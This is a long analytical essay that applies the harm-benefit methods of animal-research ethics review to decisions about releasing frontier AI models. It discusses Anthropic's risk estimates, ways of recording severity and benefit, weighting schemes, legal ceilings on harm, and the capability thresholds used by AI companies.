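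The first figure may be too low. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites the view of US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Anthropic could reply that these programmes may not be trying to make anything worse than COVID-19. That is fair, but a state would be more likely to try if it thought it could succeed.

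This makes the steps depend on each other, so multiplying the average probability of each step underestimates the risk. For example, novel weapons might be equally likely to be hard or easier to make. If they are hard to make, the chance of an attempt and the chance that it succeeds are both 1%. If they are easier, both are 10%. The average for each step is 5.5%, and multiplying the averages gives 0.30%. But the overall risk is 0.01% in the hard case and 1% in the easier one, which averages about 0.5%, so multiplying the averages misses two-fifths of the risk.

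An actor may also try more than once. Three independent attempts with a 10% chance each would have a 27% chance of at least one success, which would raise the top of Anthropic's range from 2% to about 5%. Mowshowitz also thinks the estimated chance of use is far too low, especially for accidental releases, given their history.

The most serious objection is that the whole threat model could be wrong. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Anthropic has missed something important and the real risk is 20% per decade. That possibility alone adds one percentage point to the estimate, 10 times a mid-range figure of one in 1,000. Anthropic acknowledges that this threat model is especially uncertain, so readers should not take one in 50 as an upper limit.

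Even so, the multiplication is more useful than a label. Mowshowitz can dispute the chance of use because Anthropic gave a figure, and anyone who thinks the right figure is twice as high can see that the total doubles. A reviewer should use the result to find the assumptions that matter most, and should weigh the whole range against the benefits.

### What an AI severity record should state

A reviewer of the protein model needs more than one of four classes. A short record with five entries would be enough for each serious threat. Here it is for the arthritis study and for novel biological weapons, using Anthropic's estimate:

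| Entry | Arthritis study | Novel biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Almost certain | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade in total, with the part AI adds still to be estimated |
| Scale | Moderate suffering for 180 mice | At least 10 times the damage of COVID-19 |
| Reversibility | Staff can end the experiment for any mouse, usually by killing it | Nobody can recall a pathogen once it is spreading |
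| Who bears the harm | Mice in one laboratory | Potentially anyone, including people who never used a model |
| Quality of evidence | Earlier studies that used the same procedure | Judgement about an event that has never happened |

The developer should give each probability for a stated time period, say which safeguards the estimate assumes, and list absolute and marginal risk on separate lines. A range such as "one million to 100 million deaths" describes the scale of a harm better than "catastrophic", which people use for very different events. Even the International AI Safety Report and the EU's Code of Practice differ on which outcomes count as loss of control over AI.

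The reversibility rating should cover whether the company can undo both the decision and the harm, so the entry should include how long it would take the company to notice misuse and what it could still stop by then.

The quality of evidence needs its own entry so that readers don't mistake a change in confidence for a change in danger. In August, Anthropic could have recorded that its best estimate of misalignment risk was still very low, but that the cybersecurity incidents had weakened the argument for that estimate and so raised the upper end of the range.

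## Testing the claimed benefits

If the arthritis mice suffer more than the immunologist predicted, her evaluators can find out within weeks. Her prediction of benefit is much harder to check. She expects the study to give drug developers a new target, but a drug could take 15 years, other people would have to develop it, and they might fail for reasons unrelated to her findings. She also has an incentive to overstate the benefit, because she writes the prediction herself and wants the authorisation.

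Animal research committees get little help with testing claimed benefits. *Current concepts of Harm–Benefit Analysis of Animal Experiments* (Brønstad, Newcomer and colleagues, 2016) reports that committees in many institutions find the factors used in the analysis poorly defined or lacking. In *Harm-Benefit Analysis May Not Be the Best Approach to Ensure Minimal Harms* (2020), Gutfreund draws on years as head of an animal research committee to argue that the analysis can lead to decisions that are bad for both research and animal welfare. This could happen if a committee rewarded large promises, because it would favour a painful experiment on a famous disease over a milder one whose author admitted that she didn't know where it might lead.

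### What counts as a benefit

Eggel and Grimm (2018), in *Necessary, but Not Sufficient*, examine the concept of benefit in project evaluation under the Directive. The word can be read in two ways, and both cause problems. If a benefit has to be something people can use, such as a treatment, basic research is hard to justify, even though the Directive permits it. A scientist who studies how a zebrafish regrows a damaged fin cannot honestly name a treatment that will follow, so she would have to invent one or give up. If new knowledge counts as a benefit in itself, her study can pass, but every competent experiment produces some new knowledge. Knowledge would then be necessary for approval, but if it were also sufficient, evaluators would have to approve almost any competent experiment.

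The composite method described earlier avoids part of this difficulty, since it weighs harm against what the researchers will learn and gives the hoped-for use a minor role. Evaluators still have to grade that knowledge by judging how much the answer would matter and whether the experiment can provide it.

A general-purpose model resembles basic research in that its developer cannot list everything people will do with it. Its new capabilities correspond to the new knowledge that research produces. Almost every frontier model can do something its predecessors could not, so a new capability alone should not justify a release.

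### Why a badly designed study has no benefit to weigh

Sena and Currie (2019) write in *How our approaches to assessing benefits and harms can be improved* that evaluators generally judge how likely a benefit is by the scientific question and the calibre of the scientist. Funders have often judged both already, which may influence the evaluating committee. But Sena and Currie find no evidence that academic success is associated with reliable experiments. They propose that evaluators examine three kinds of validity.

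Internal validity is whether the treatment caused the result. If the immunologist chose which mice received the antibody and then scored their lameness herself, she might give the antibody to the healthier mice or see the improvement she hoped for. She can prevent this by assigning mice at random and having them scored by someone who doesn't know which ones were treated. External validity is whether a result holds elsewhere. Most animal studies of stroke have used young, healthy male rats, although many stroke patients are old or have diabetes or high blood pressure, and treatments work less well in animals with such conditions. Construct validity is whether a measurement captures what it is meant to. A swollen paw is easy to measure, but patients with arthritis may care more about pain.

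How much a positive result should raise confidence in a drug depends on the experiment's design. Suppose laboratories test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work. With a good design, they detect 80% of the working drugs and wrongly pass 5% of the useless ones. That gives 80 true successes and 45 false ones, so a drug that passes has a 64% chance of working, up from 10% before the test. With too few animals, they might detect only 20% of the working drugs, and careless scoring might make 20% of the useless ones look effective. That would give 20 true successes and 180 false ones, so a drug that passed would still have only a 10% chance of working.

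In the second case, the evaluators have no benefit to weigh, however terrible the disease. Most flawed studies still provide some evidence, but less than they seem to. Evaluators should give early, exploratory work more freedom than a study meant to settle whether a drug is ready for patients. Even a well-designed study may have little benefit if its question is trivial.

In 2016, Vogt and colleagues examined whether Swiss applications contained the information needed for such a check. Sena and Currie report that only 2–19% of the protocols mentioned any given measure to reduce bias, compared with 0–34% of the corresponding publications. Evaluators therefore usually had no written information for judging whether an experiment could produce the promised knowledge. Some applicants may have taken precautions without mentioning them, so these figures don't measure how many experiments were biased.

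Evaluators can also check a promised benefit against the record of similar promises. Sena and Currie describe a review of more than 1,000 stroke treatments tested in animals. Of these, 596 substantially improved the animals' outcomes, but only one of the 97 that researchers then tried in people worked. Some of the others might have worked too, but when an applicant writes that her stroke drug "could help patients", the chance is about 1% even if the drug succeeds in animals and reaches human trials. Because disappointing experiments often go unpublished, published results also overstate treatment effects, by about a third according to Sena and Currie.

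Often nobody assembles this evidence until it is too late. *Can prospective systematic reviews of animal studies improve clinical translation?* describes how researchers found that nimodipine had no important effect on acute stroke in human trials, then went back to the animal studies and concluded that these had never provided convincing grounds for the trials. Later reviews reached similar conclusions about laser therapy for wounds and a booster vaccine against tuberculosis.

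### The research behind six treatments

Pound and Nicol (2018), in *Retrospective harm benefit analysis of pre-clinical animal research for six treatment interventions*, compared the harm animals had suffered with the benefit patients had actually received. They started from a 2007 review by Perel and colleagues, who gathered 228 animal studies of six treatments whose effects in people were already clear. Pound and Nicol obtained 212 usable studies, published between 1967 and 2005 and involving about 27,000 animals.

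To score harm, they asked six animal-welfare specialists to rate the typical procedures for each treatment on the EU severity scale. They took ratings of research quality from the earlier review, which based them on precautions such as random assignment and blind scoring. All six groups of studies were rated "poor". They also used each study's citation count as a rough measure of its influence. They judged clinical benefit by whether the animal results agreed with the human results and whether doctors used the treatment. They then combined the three ratings for each group in Bateson's cube.

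| Treatment | Studies | Harm to animals | Animal and human results agree? | In medical use? | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisphosphonates for osteoporosis | 16 | Mostly moderate | Yes | Yes | Only the moderate studies |
| Clot-dissolving drugs for stroke | 97 | Mostly severe | Yes | Yes, for some patients | No |
| Corticosteroids before premature birth | 56 | Mostly moderate to severe | Partly | Yes | No |
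| Corticosteroids for head injury | 17 | Mostly severe | No | Not routinely | No |
| Tirilazad for stroke | 18 | Severe | No | No | No |
| Antifibrinolytics for bleeding | 8 | Mild to severe | Animal results inconclusive | Yes | Could not be assessed |

At most 14 of the 212 studies (under 7%) were permissible. The worst cases were tirilazad and corticosteroids for head injury. Both helped animals, but in people tirilazad increased the risk of death or dependency and corticosteroids increased deaths.

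The 93% figure combines evidence about benefits with a moral judgement about harm, so it does not show that 93% of the studies were useless. Those two treatments account for only 35 studies, or 17% of the sample. Studies of the clot-dissolving drugs account for 46%, and they failed because the cube rules out severe suffering even when the treatment helps patients. Someone who thought severe suffering could sometimes be justified might have approved many of them.

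Hindsight also makes the original decisions look worse than they may have been. If evaluators approve 10 studies that each have a one in 10 chance of leading to a treatment, they should expect about nine not to lead to one, and could still be right to approve all 10. This defence is weaker for 11 of the studies, which appeared after a review of human trials had established the treatment's effect. Some were probably under way by then, but anyone proposing a new study of this kind would need to explain what was left to learn.

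The sample was not random either, and Perel and colleagues did not explain why they chose these six treatments. Every treatment had reached human trials, so the sample leaves out drugs that researchers abandoned after bad results in animals. The method therefore misses a real benefit of animal research, which is sparing patients dangerous drugs. The comparison is also not evidence that the animal studies caused the benefits it counts, since the first human studies of clot-dissolving drugs came before the animal studies in the sample.

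The harm ratings may be too high where researchers gave painkillers without reporting it, although Pound and Nicol cite evidence that when papers didn't mention pain relief, researchers usually hadn't given it. They also stress that they were not auditing harm-benefit analysis, because the law did not yet require it where most of the studies took place. Their work is better evidence that scientists overestimate benefits than that formal review misses those overestimates. It also shows that people can use published papers to check claimed benefits afterwards.

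### Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier

The European Commission's expert group warned evaluators about applicants who claim benefits unrelated to their project. A developer that cites the benefits of its own success raises the same difficulty. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic spends about four pages on the benefits of operating as a frontier AI company, and supports each kind with reasons or examples:

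- For beneficial uses, it cites discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits and specialised research tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days.
- It argues that only a frontier company is well placed to make safety practices cheap enough for competitors to adopt, because otherwise it would "simply be theorizing" about what is practical.
- It believes that building leading models gives it credibility when it advises governments and the public. For example, it supported California's SB 53, which passed.

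The argument has some strengths. Anthropic counts as a benefit only what it adds beyond the rest of the industry, which is the right baseline. It says it doesn't want to do whatever it takes to preserve its position. Some of its claims can also be checked. If the benefit of a safety practice depends on competitors adopting it, a reviewer can ask which competitors have adopted it and when.

But the evidence would not satisfy a careful evaluator of animal research. The number of scientists who use a tool measures its popularity, and they might have learned just as much with a different tool. SB 53 might have passed without Anthropic's support. Anthropic also chose the examples itself, and a reader could not tell from the section whether any programme had failed.

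A further problem is that staying at the frontier, which makes these benefits possible, also causes harm. Anthropic acknowledges that building powerful models may help others build them faster. Competitors can train on its models' outputs, learn from leaked ideas or attract investors who have seen Anthropic succeed, and they may not have comparable safeguards. Anthropic says it isn't obvious whether this acceleration does more good than harm, because it leaves less time to study risks and pass laws, for example, but may preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian governments. The company treats the issue as a caveat to its finding that risks are low. But every benefit on its list depends on staying at the frontier, so the harm from staying there should be weighed against those benefits.

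Anthropic's risk-benefit determination in February was only two sentences long. The company said that its work to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because that work kept Anthropic in a position to do potentially beneficial things. The determination relied mostly on the finding that risks were low, and Anthropic wrote that the benefits section might become "more load-bearing" if risks rose. This approach is reasonable while risks are low, because a small benefit is enough to justify a small risk.

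Any mistake about the risks also carries over into the determination. METR found that one of the four risk ratings, for automated research, rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. If the true risk were 10 times higher than Anthropic thought, the benefits might still outweigh it, but nobody could tell, because the company had not estimated how large they were. Anthropic later gave a range of probabilities for novel biological weapons, and it should estimate benefits the same way.

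By August, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment, which arguably met the condition it had set. Axios reported that the company was not slowing development broadly. The August Risk Report again concluded that Anthropic's work passed the test. According to Mowshowitz, the benefits listed in the report included the delayed release of one powerful model, limits on the use of Anthropic's models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, support for safety laws, strong safeguards, alignment research and publication of what the company had learned about risks.

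Several of these claimed benefits are ways of doing less harm. They can persuade other companies to behave better, which is a benefit, but their direct effect is already included in the risk rating, so counting it again would distort the result. Suppose safeguards reduce a model's expected harm from 10 to 4 on some scale. If the developer counts the 6 points of avoided harm as a benefit, the model passes because 6 points of benefit outweigh 4 of harm, even if the model is useful to nobody.

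Mowshowitz finds some merit in several of Anthropic's claims, but objects that the company "cannot be objective about this". The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the report but had not done so. Somebody has to write the first draft, Anthropic knows its own work best, and a self-interested claim can be correct. The objection is still stronger here than it would be for a test result, which another laboratory can try to repeat. It is also hard to imagine a developer that believes it is less responsible than its competitors, and any developer that believes it is more responsible could use the same argument to justify staying ahead of them.

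According to a news item carried by Webull, the August conclusion was that current deployment benefits outweigh "identified risks". Readers could reasonably ask for the benefits to be identified just as carefully. Anthropic states in its policy that it aims for the benefits of its models to exceed their costs, and it cannot know whether they do unless it measures both.

### Measured benefits

Researchers have measured some benefits of AI, and the results depend heavily on what they count. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised software developers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. Developers may have spent some of the extra effort on improvements that a count of releases misses, and the benefits may take time to appear. But a company that reported only coding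 activity could overstate the gain in finished software sixfold. Downloads are a better measure of benefit than releases, because a program has to be installed before it can help anyone.

One example from medicine is more encouraging. Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish trial in The Lancet in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms than the pairs did. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced the work of reading scans by 44%.

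Because the researchers assigned women at random, they could be fairly confident that AI caused the difference. Cancers that appeared between screenings, an outcome closer to what patients care about, were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant and could have been chance. The trial also doesn't show how many lives AI saved. Finding a cancer earlier helps only if earlier treatment changes what happens to the patient.

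The trial is good evidence for using AI in breast screening, but not for releasing a new general-purpose model, because the hospitals used a specialised system for reading mammograms. A developer that cited the trial in defence of a frontier model would be claiming the benefits of a safer alternative, a mistake that the replacement test would reveal.

The developer also has to measure the version that people will receive. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers two configurations of the same model. Mythos 5.1, which is available to vetted users, leads on most of the company's internal and partner tests in the life sciences, including protein design. Fable 5.1, the public version, has safeguards that block some biology tasks, so a reviewer deciding on public release should not credit it with everything Mythos 5.1 can do. Even for vetted users, a high score shows that the model could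 be useful in a laboratory but doesn't establish that the laboratory will discover more.

The company could test the protein model's claimed benefits before a general release. It could choose 100 of the 200 vetted laboratories at random to receive the model now and give it to the other 100 six months later. Just before the second group received it, independent researchers would compare how many useful proteins each group had found and how many had passed further tests. Random assignment would prevent the company from giving early access to the laboratories most likely to succeed. The comparison would be much better evidence than customer testimonials, but it would be too short to measure any effect on patients, and expert laboratories might gain more than ordinary users would.

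Before a training run, there is no model to test in this way. The nearest evidence is what the previous model achieved, so the developer should have to measure that and explain what the new one would add. If the previous model had doubled the number of protein designs without increasing the number that worked, the developer would need a good explanation for forecasting medical breakthroughs from a larger one.

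### What a benefit record should state

For each major benefit, a developer should state who gains, how much, when, how likely the gain is, what evidence supports the claim, and what would be lost by waiting six months. The last question is useful because developers tend to describe the value of having a model at all, while the reviewer often has to decide only whether to release it now or later.

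The difference can be large. Suppose the protein model has a 5% chance of leading to a drug that saves 2,000 lives a year, and that without the model researchers would find the same drug two years later. Never releasing the model would result in 200 more deaths on average, which is 5% of the 4,000 lives lost during those two years. Waiting six months for better safeguards would result in 50, or fewer if the laboratories were too busy to start sooner or if clinical trials caused most of the delay. The developer could truthfully advertise a drug that saves 2,000 lives a year, but that figure is 40 times the expected deaths from the six-month wait.

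The table applies the record to the arthritis study, to this imaginary release and to one of the benefits in Anthropic's February report.

| Entry | Arthritis study | Protein model for vetted laboratories | Anthropic's influence on AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains | Other researchers, and perhaps patients later | Drug researchers, and perhaps patients later | The public, if better laws result |
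| How much | An answer about one protein's role in joint damage | 2,000 lives a year if a drug succeeds | Not estimated |
| When | About a year for the answer, perhaps 15 for a drug | Months for laboratories, years for patients | Some already claimed, more expected as AI advances |
| How likely | An even chance of a clear answer, with a drug much less likely | 5% for the drug | Not estimated |
| Evidence | The design of the experiment and earlier studies | A randomised comparison of laboratories | Examples chosen by the company |
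| Lost by waiting six months | Half a year's delay to the answer | About 50 lives on average | Depends on whether governments would stop listening |

A benefit may be real even if its entry is empty. Influence on policy, for example, may be worth more than any single drug, but nobody can run a randomised trial of it. Reviewers can still use the empty entries to see which claims need more support before they can justify a serious risk. Anthropic could fill some of them by naming a policy it expects to influence and checking a year later whether officials used its evidence.

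Sometimes waiting does serious harm. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, published in April 2026, the security executive Alex Stamos estimated that open-weight models would catch up in only about six months. If he was right, a six-month delay would have left defenders no time to repair their software with the model's help before attackers had similar tools. That is a strong reason to give defenders access quickly, but a developer could do so without releasing the model to everyone.

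## Weighing harms against benefits, and limits that no benefit can outweigh

The reviewer of the protein model now has two records, one of a small chance of a very large harm and one of a modest chance of a useful drug. Someone has to decide whether the benefits justify the harms. For animal experiments, people have proposed making this decision with a diagram, a points system or a structured discussion. European law also limits what an experiment may do to an animal, and some AI companies have set limits for their models.

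### Bateson's cube

In 1986, when Britain was about to pass its law on animal experiments, the biologist Patrick Bateson published a cube in *New Scientist* for judging whether an experiment should go ahead. Its axes are how much the animals suffer, the quality of the research, and the likelihood of benefit, and each proposed experiment is a point inside it. Bateson marked off a region where suffering is high and quality and likely benefit are low, and ruled out experiments there. Good research that causes little suffering stays outside the region even if its benefits are uncertain, so the cube allows basic research.

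Sena and Currie call the second axis quality, while Grimm, Olsson and Sandøe (2019) call it importance in *Harm–benefit analysis – what is the added value?*. A committee has to choose between the two because a rigorous experiment can answer a trivial question.

The axes of Bateson's cube have no common unit, as Sena and Currie point out, and Bateson did not intend it as a formula for trading suffering against benefit. In later work he described fair-minded people with very different views finding ways to agree. A committee therefore still has to decide where to draw the boundary between the studies it permits and those it refuses. Pound and Nicol drew it so that severe suffering was never permissible, which is why they rejected many studies of a treatment that works.

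Bateson's cube needs a change before anyone can use it for AI. It has an axis for the likelihood of benefit but none for the likelihood of harm, because a scientist who induces arthritis in mice is almost certain to hurt them. For a frontier model, the likelihood of harm is often the main thing in dispute. The cube would put a model with a one in a million chance of causing a pandemic in the same place as a model with a one in 10 chance. A reviewer could add a fourth axis, but a committee could then no longer take in the cube at a glance, which is its main advantage.

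### Points and weights

In 1992 the biomedical physicist David Porter published a system in *Nature* for scoring animal experiments. It covers the aim of the experiment, its chance of success, the species, the pain, the duration of any distress, the length of the experiment, the number of animals and the quality of their care. Each factor is worth up to five points, and a lower total means a less problematic experiment.

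Giving every factor the same maximum is a moral judgement. Six of Porter's eight factors concern the animals, so the aim and its chance of success account for at most 10 of the 40 points. Adding the scores also lets a good score on one factor offset a bad score on another. An experiment could get the worst possible score for pain and still have a low total because it was short, it used few animals and the animals were well cared for.

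The choice of weights can decide the result. Suppose a company proposes to release the protein model to the public, and a panel scores the proposal on five criteria, each from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). The members agree on every score and on a pass mark of 5. One member, a doctor, gives most weight to the medical benefits. Another, who plans for pandemics, gives most weight to the worst outcome and to whether anyone could reverse it.

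| Criterion | Score | Doctor's weight | Points | Planner's weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical value | 9 | 35% | 3.15 | 15% | 1.35 |
| Likelihood of that value | 6 | 25% | 1.50 | 15% | 0.90 |
| Low chance of misuse | 7 | 20% | 1.40 | 20% | 1.40 |
| Mildness of the worst outcome | 1 | 10% | 0.10 | 30% | 0.30 |
| Reversibility | 2 | 10% | 0.20 | 20% | 0.40 |
| **Total** | | | **6.35** | | **4.35** |

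The release passes with the doctor's weights and fails with the planner's. The doctor can say that her patients are ill now, while a pandemic may never happen. The planner can reply that a delayed drug still arrives, but nobody can undo a pandemic. The panel should calculate the total under every set of weights its members would defend. They need to discuss the weights only if the result changes.

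An Austrian project tried to settle such questions in advance with an algorithm that would let officials evaluate animal experiments without an ethics committee. According to Grimm and colleagues, such a scoring system needs a set of criteria, a weight for each, a way to measure them and a procedure for combining the results. The scientists, companies, officials and animal-protection groups who took part could not agree on any of the four.

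With a scoring system, an applicant could calculate her result before applying, and similar projects would get similar treatment. But scores tend to favour applied research, because a committee can count patients more easily than it can measure an advance in knowledge. It is also unclear whether the officials who applied the formula or the people who chose its weights years earlier should answer for a bad decision. In 2019 Grimm and colleagues knew of no ethics review that had used a full scoring system in practice.

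### Structured discussion

Most committees simply discuss the project. This lets them take unusual circumstances into account and makes a named group of people responsible for the result. But they may never weigh the harms against the benefits. Grimm and colleagues describe interviews with 20 members of Swedish committees, most of whom agreed that their committees discussed the "wrong" questions. One explanation is that members can reach consensus on technical details but probably not on whether a benefit justifies the suffering. In a Canadian study of 28 committee members, half did some kind of harm-benefit analysis, and only a quarter generally required the benefits to outweigh the harms.

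Committees are also inconsistent. Plous and Herzog took applications that 50 American committees had recently judged and gave each to a second committee. They found no significant relation between the first committee's recommendation and the second's. The committees agreed closely on how much pain the animals would feel, the only question that came with a detailed scale with examples. This suggests that shared scales make committees more consistent, though pain may just be easier to judge than scientific value.

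Grimm and colleagues therefore propose combining the two approaches. Applicants and committees would use the same published criteria, but the committee would discuss how much each criterion should count in the case before it. It would record its reasoning, and later committees could work out the weights implied by a series of decisions and use them as a starting point. An AI panel could do the same with the harm and benefit records for the protein model, noting which entries determined the result.

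A committee that weighs harm to animals against human benefit has already rejected the view that nobody may ever harm an animal for human benefit. Likewise, a committee that weighs the harms and benefits of a more capable AI model has rejected the view that no company should build one at all. Discussion does not make either committee neutral, and each should admit that it has rejected these views instead of presenting its decision as one that every reasonable person would accept.

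### Comparing things that have no common unit

All of these methods face the problem of incommensurability. Pain in a mouse and knowledge about a protein have no common unit, so critics compare weighing them to adding apples and oranges. A mild version of this objection holds that nobody can say how much knowledge equals an hour of pain, which rules out a meaningful sum but may still allow other kinds of comparison. A stronger version holds that nobody can compare the two at all, so a committee that claims the benefits outweigh the harms is only reporting its preferences.

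The strong version is hard to believe, because people often rank things without a common unit. Nearly everyone would agree that a new shade of lipstick does not justify blinding a rabbit and that a vaccine against a deadly disease justifies pricking one with a needle. Ranking is less helpful in close cases. Suppose a committee cannot decide whether the arthritis study's benefits justify its harms. If the two were exactly balanced, using one fewer mouse would decide the matter in favour of the study. Most undecided committees would remain undecided, which suggests that the harms and benefits were never equal and that measuring them more precisely would not resolve the question.

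A committee can make more progress by comparing the project with past cases. If it refused a study last year that was expected to cause less suffering and bring more benefit, it should refuse this one. This only requires comparing harms with harms and benefits with benefits, so the committee doesn't need a common unit for the two. Grimm and colleagues want committees to consider both the project and the precedent their decision sets, so that committees gradually learn how much harm is acceptable for each kind of benefit.

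Precedent is a weaker guide for AI because there have been few comparable decisions, and most were not made by an independent body. A bad release could also be used to justify the next one, just as each of the five releases in the earlier example raised the baseline for the one after it.

The committee can also give reasons instead of a sum, as a court does when it chooses between privacy and free speech. A useful reason identifies a fact that would have changed the decision. "The benefits outweigh the risks" does not do this. The committee could write that it approved the protein model for 200 laboratories because vetting removed most of the risk of misuse, and that it would have refused if the laboratories could pass their access on to others. A later reviewer could then check whether any laboratory had passed on its access.

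Harms and benefits are in one way easier to compare for AI than for animal research. Drugs save human lives and pathogens take them, so a reviewer of the protein model can compare lives saved with lives lost. But some of the losses people fear, such as losing control over their own future, are at least as hard to compare with a cure for arthritis as a mouse's pain is.

### What weighing adds to the Three Rs

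Although weighing harms against benefits is difficult, Grimm and colleagues argue that it adds something important to checking that an experiment has a permitted purpose and complies with the Three Rs, because it shows that minimising harm is no longer enough. The Three Rs do not require anyone to ask whether the goal is worth the pain that remains. A committee that weighs can refuse an experiment that is as humane as possible but too trivial to justify the harm to the animals.

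They also credit weighing with giving the animals' interests a significant place in the decision, and with leading people to demand that committees be open, consistent and fair. These advantages are less distinctive, since a committee could publish its reasons and treat applicants alike without weighing anything. The main gain is the power to refuse a well-designed but unimportant project, and this would be useful for AI too. Good safeguards can show that a developer has reduced the risk without showing that the model is worth the risk that remains.

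Writers on animal research often call harm-benefit analysis utilitarian, after the moral theory that judges actions by their effects on everyone's welfare. The label makes the procedure sound better founded than it is, because a utilitarian would compare the arthritis study with the best alternative use of the same money and staff, including uses outside research. A committee usually asks only whether the study does more good than harm, so it could approve the study even if the money would do 10 times as much good elsewhere.

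Committees also treat speculative benefits and harms differently. They will count the benefit of a drug that might exist in 15 years if other scientists, companies and regulators all do their part, but the only harm they count is the suffering that the experiment itself will cause. They do not usually consider whether the experiment might draw money away from a neglected field or encourage similar experiments, although these effects are no more speculative than the drug. A utilitarian would need a consistent rule for speculative benefits and harms.

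Finally, a committee decides what the law permits, not what is morally best. In a society whose members disagree about morality, a public authority should not enforce one moral theory. People can accept the procedure without being utilitarians, which helps anyone who wants to use it for AI. The uneven treatment of speculation, however, is a fault to avoid, for example when a developer counts the indirect benefits of staying at the frontier but not the indirect harms.

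### When the harm is a catastrophe

A common way to handle rare disasters is to multiply the loss by its probability. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and has a probability between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, the range for novel biological weapons in "Rating the harms". Suppose also that a model would bring $20 billion of benefits over the same decade and, for the moment, that it is responsible for the whole risk.

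| Estimate | Chance per decade | Expected loss | Compared with the $20 billion benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | 1 in 20,000 | $0.5 billion | Benefit is 40 times larger |
| Geometric middle | 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | Benefit is twice as large |
| Arithmetic middle | About 1 in 100 | $100 billion | Loss is 5 times larger |
| High end | 1 in 50 | $200 billion | Loss is 10 times larger |

The verdict depends on the estimate, and even a reviewer who sensibly chooses the middle of the range can get either answer. The geometric middle, which is 20 times the low end and a twentieth of the high end, leads to approval, while the arithmetic middle, the ordinary average of the two ends, leads to rejection. The high end also strongly affects the expected loss, even when it is unlikely. A reviewer who gives the low figure a 90% chance and the high figure a 10% chance would expect a loss of about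 $20.5 billion, which is just enough to reject the model.

The calculation is still useful because it identifies the probability at which the answer changes, here 1 in 500. The reviewer can then look for evidence that the true probability is above or below that, which is easier than estimating it exactly. The answer also depends on how much of the risk the model adds. If it added only a tenth, the expected loss would be between $0.05 billion and $20 billion, and the release would break even at worst.

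An expected loss doesn't show how bad the worst outcome could be. A 1 in 50 chance of losing $10 trillion has the same expected loss as a certain bill for $200 billion, but a large economy could pay the bill and carry on. Small risks also add up. A company that makes 10 decisions, each with a separate 1% chance of catastrophe, has almost a 10% chance of causing at least one.

Multiplying probability by severity cannot distinguish between large and small risks of human extinction if extinction is treated as infinitely bad. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, observe that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would then make the severity look infinite. Every model with any such chance would fail, whether it was one in 10 or one in a trillion. They suggest the British principle of reducing risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than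 they were worth. That is a practical rule for engineers, but if the harm is infinite, no cost of reducing it can be disproportionate. The rule works only if reviewers treat the harm as very large but finite, or set a limit on the probability and stop multiplying.

American officials faced a similar problem with gain-of-function research, in which scientists study a virus by giving it new abilities, such as spreading more easily. In 2014 the US government paused funding for some of this work on influenza, SARS and MERS. It then commissioned a study from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, which published *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research* in 2016.

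The report's analysts put numbers on the risk of accidents, mostly by comparing altered viruses with natural ones, because data on how often laboratories have accidents were poor. They described the benefits in words and gave no overall figure for whether the benefits exceed the risks, so the government's biosecurity advisers had to make that judgement. The advisers recommended extra review for a small subset of the research, with conditions that included that there was no safer way to answer the same question and that the benefits justified the risks. They also concluded that some studies should not take place.

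A thorough study would probably likewise show an AI developer which models and uses are most dangerous and which benefits people could get in safer ways, but someone would still have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Legal ceilings on animal suffering

The Directive sets some limits that the committee cannot override. Article 15 prohibits procedures that cause severe pain, suffering or distress that is likely to be long-lasting and cannot be relieved. Many severe procedures remain legal because they do not meet all of these conditions. Article 8 forbids experiments on great apes, such as chimpanzees and gorillas.

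Both rules have exceptions. A country may allow suffering above the ceiling for exceptional and scientifically justifiable reasons. It may allow an experiment on great apes only to preserve the species or to respond to an unexpected outbreak of a life-threatening or debilitating human disease, and only if no other species or method would work. In either case, it must immediately explain its decision to the European Commission and the other member states. The Commission then authorises the exception for a fixed period or requires the country to revoke it.

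A large enough benefit can therefore outweigh even these limits. They are still much firmer than ordinary weighing, because only the scientist's government can invoke the exception, another body checks the decision, and the permission expires.

The moral argument for a ceiling is that there are things nobody should do to an animal, however useful the result. Many of the Canadian committee members took this view and said there must be an upper limit on harm regardless of benefit. The practical argument is that an optimistic applicant can always promise a larger benefit, and with a ceiling, no promise can justify harm above it. The drawback is that a ceiling may occasionally block an experiment that would have saved many lives, which is why the exceptions exist.

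### Capability thresholds

The first version of Meta's framework (Meta, 2025) combined a limit on model capabilities with a weighing of risks and benefits. Meta would stop developing a model if it would uniquely enable one of the company's disaster scenarios and safeguards could not prevent this. Below that critical level, Meta would consider both risks and benefits, but it would not release a model rated as high risk until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. This structure was sensible and close to the Directive's. But Meta controlled the limit, and in 2026 it dropped the requirement to stop development.

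OpenAI has a similar critical level. In biology, a model reaches it by enabling an expert to create a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or by completing the engineering of a biological threat without human help. In AI research, one way a model can reach it is by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months.

OpenAI sets limits of this kind only for harms that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These conditions keep the list short enough to act on, but they exclude harms that nobody knows how to measure, however severe, and harms that build up slowly but can be remedied.

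Astra, whose development OpenAI partly paused in August 2026, was the first model to reach the critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company released it two days later. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company had first significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions.

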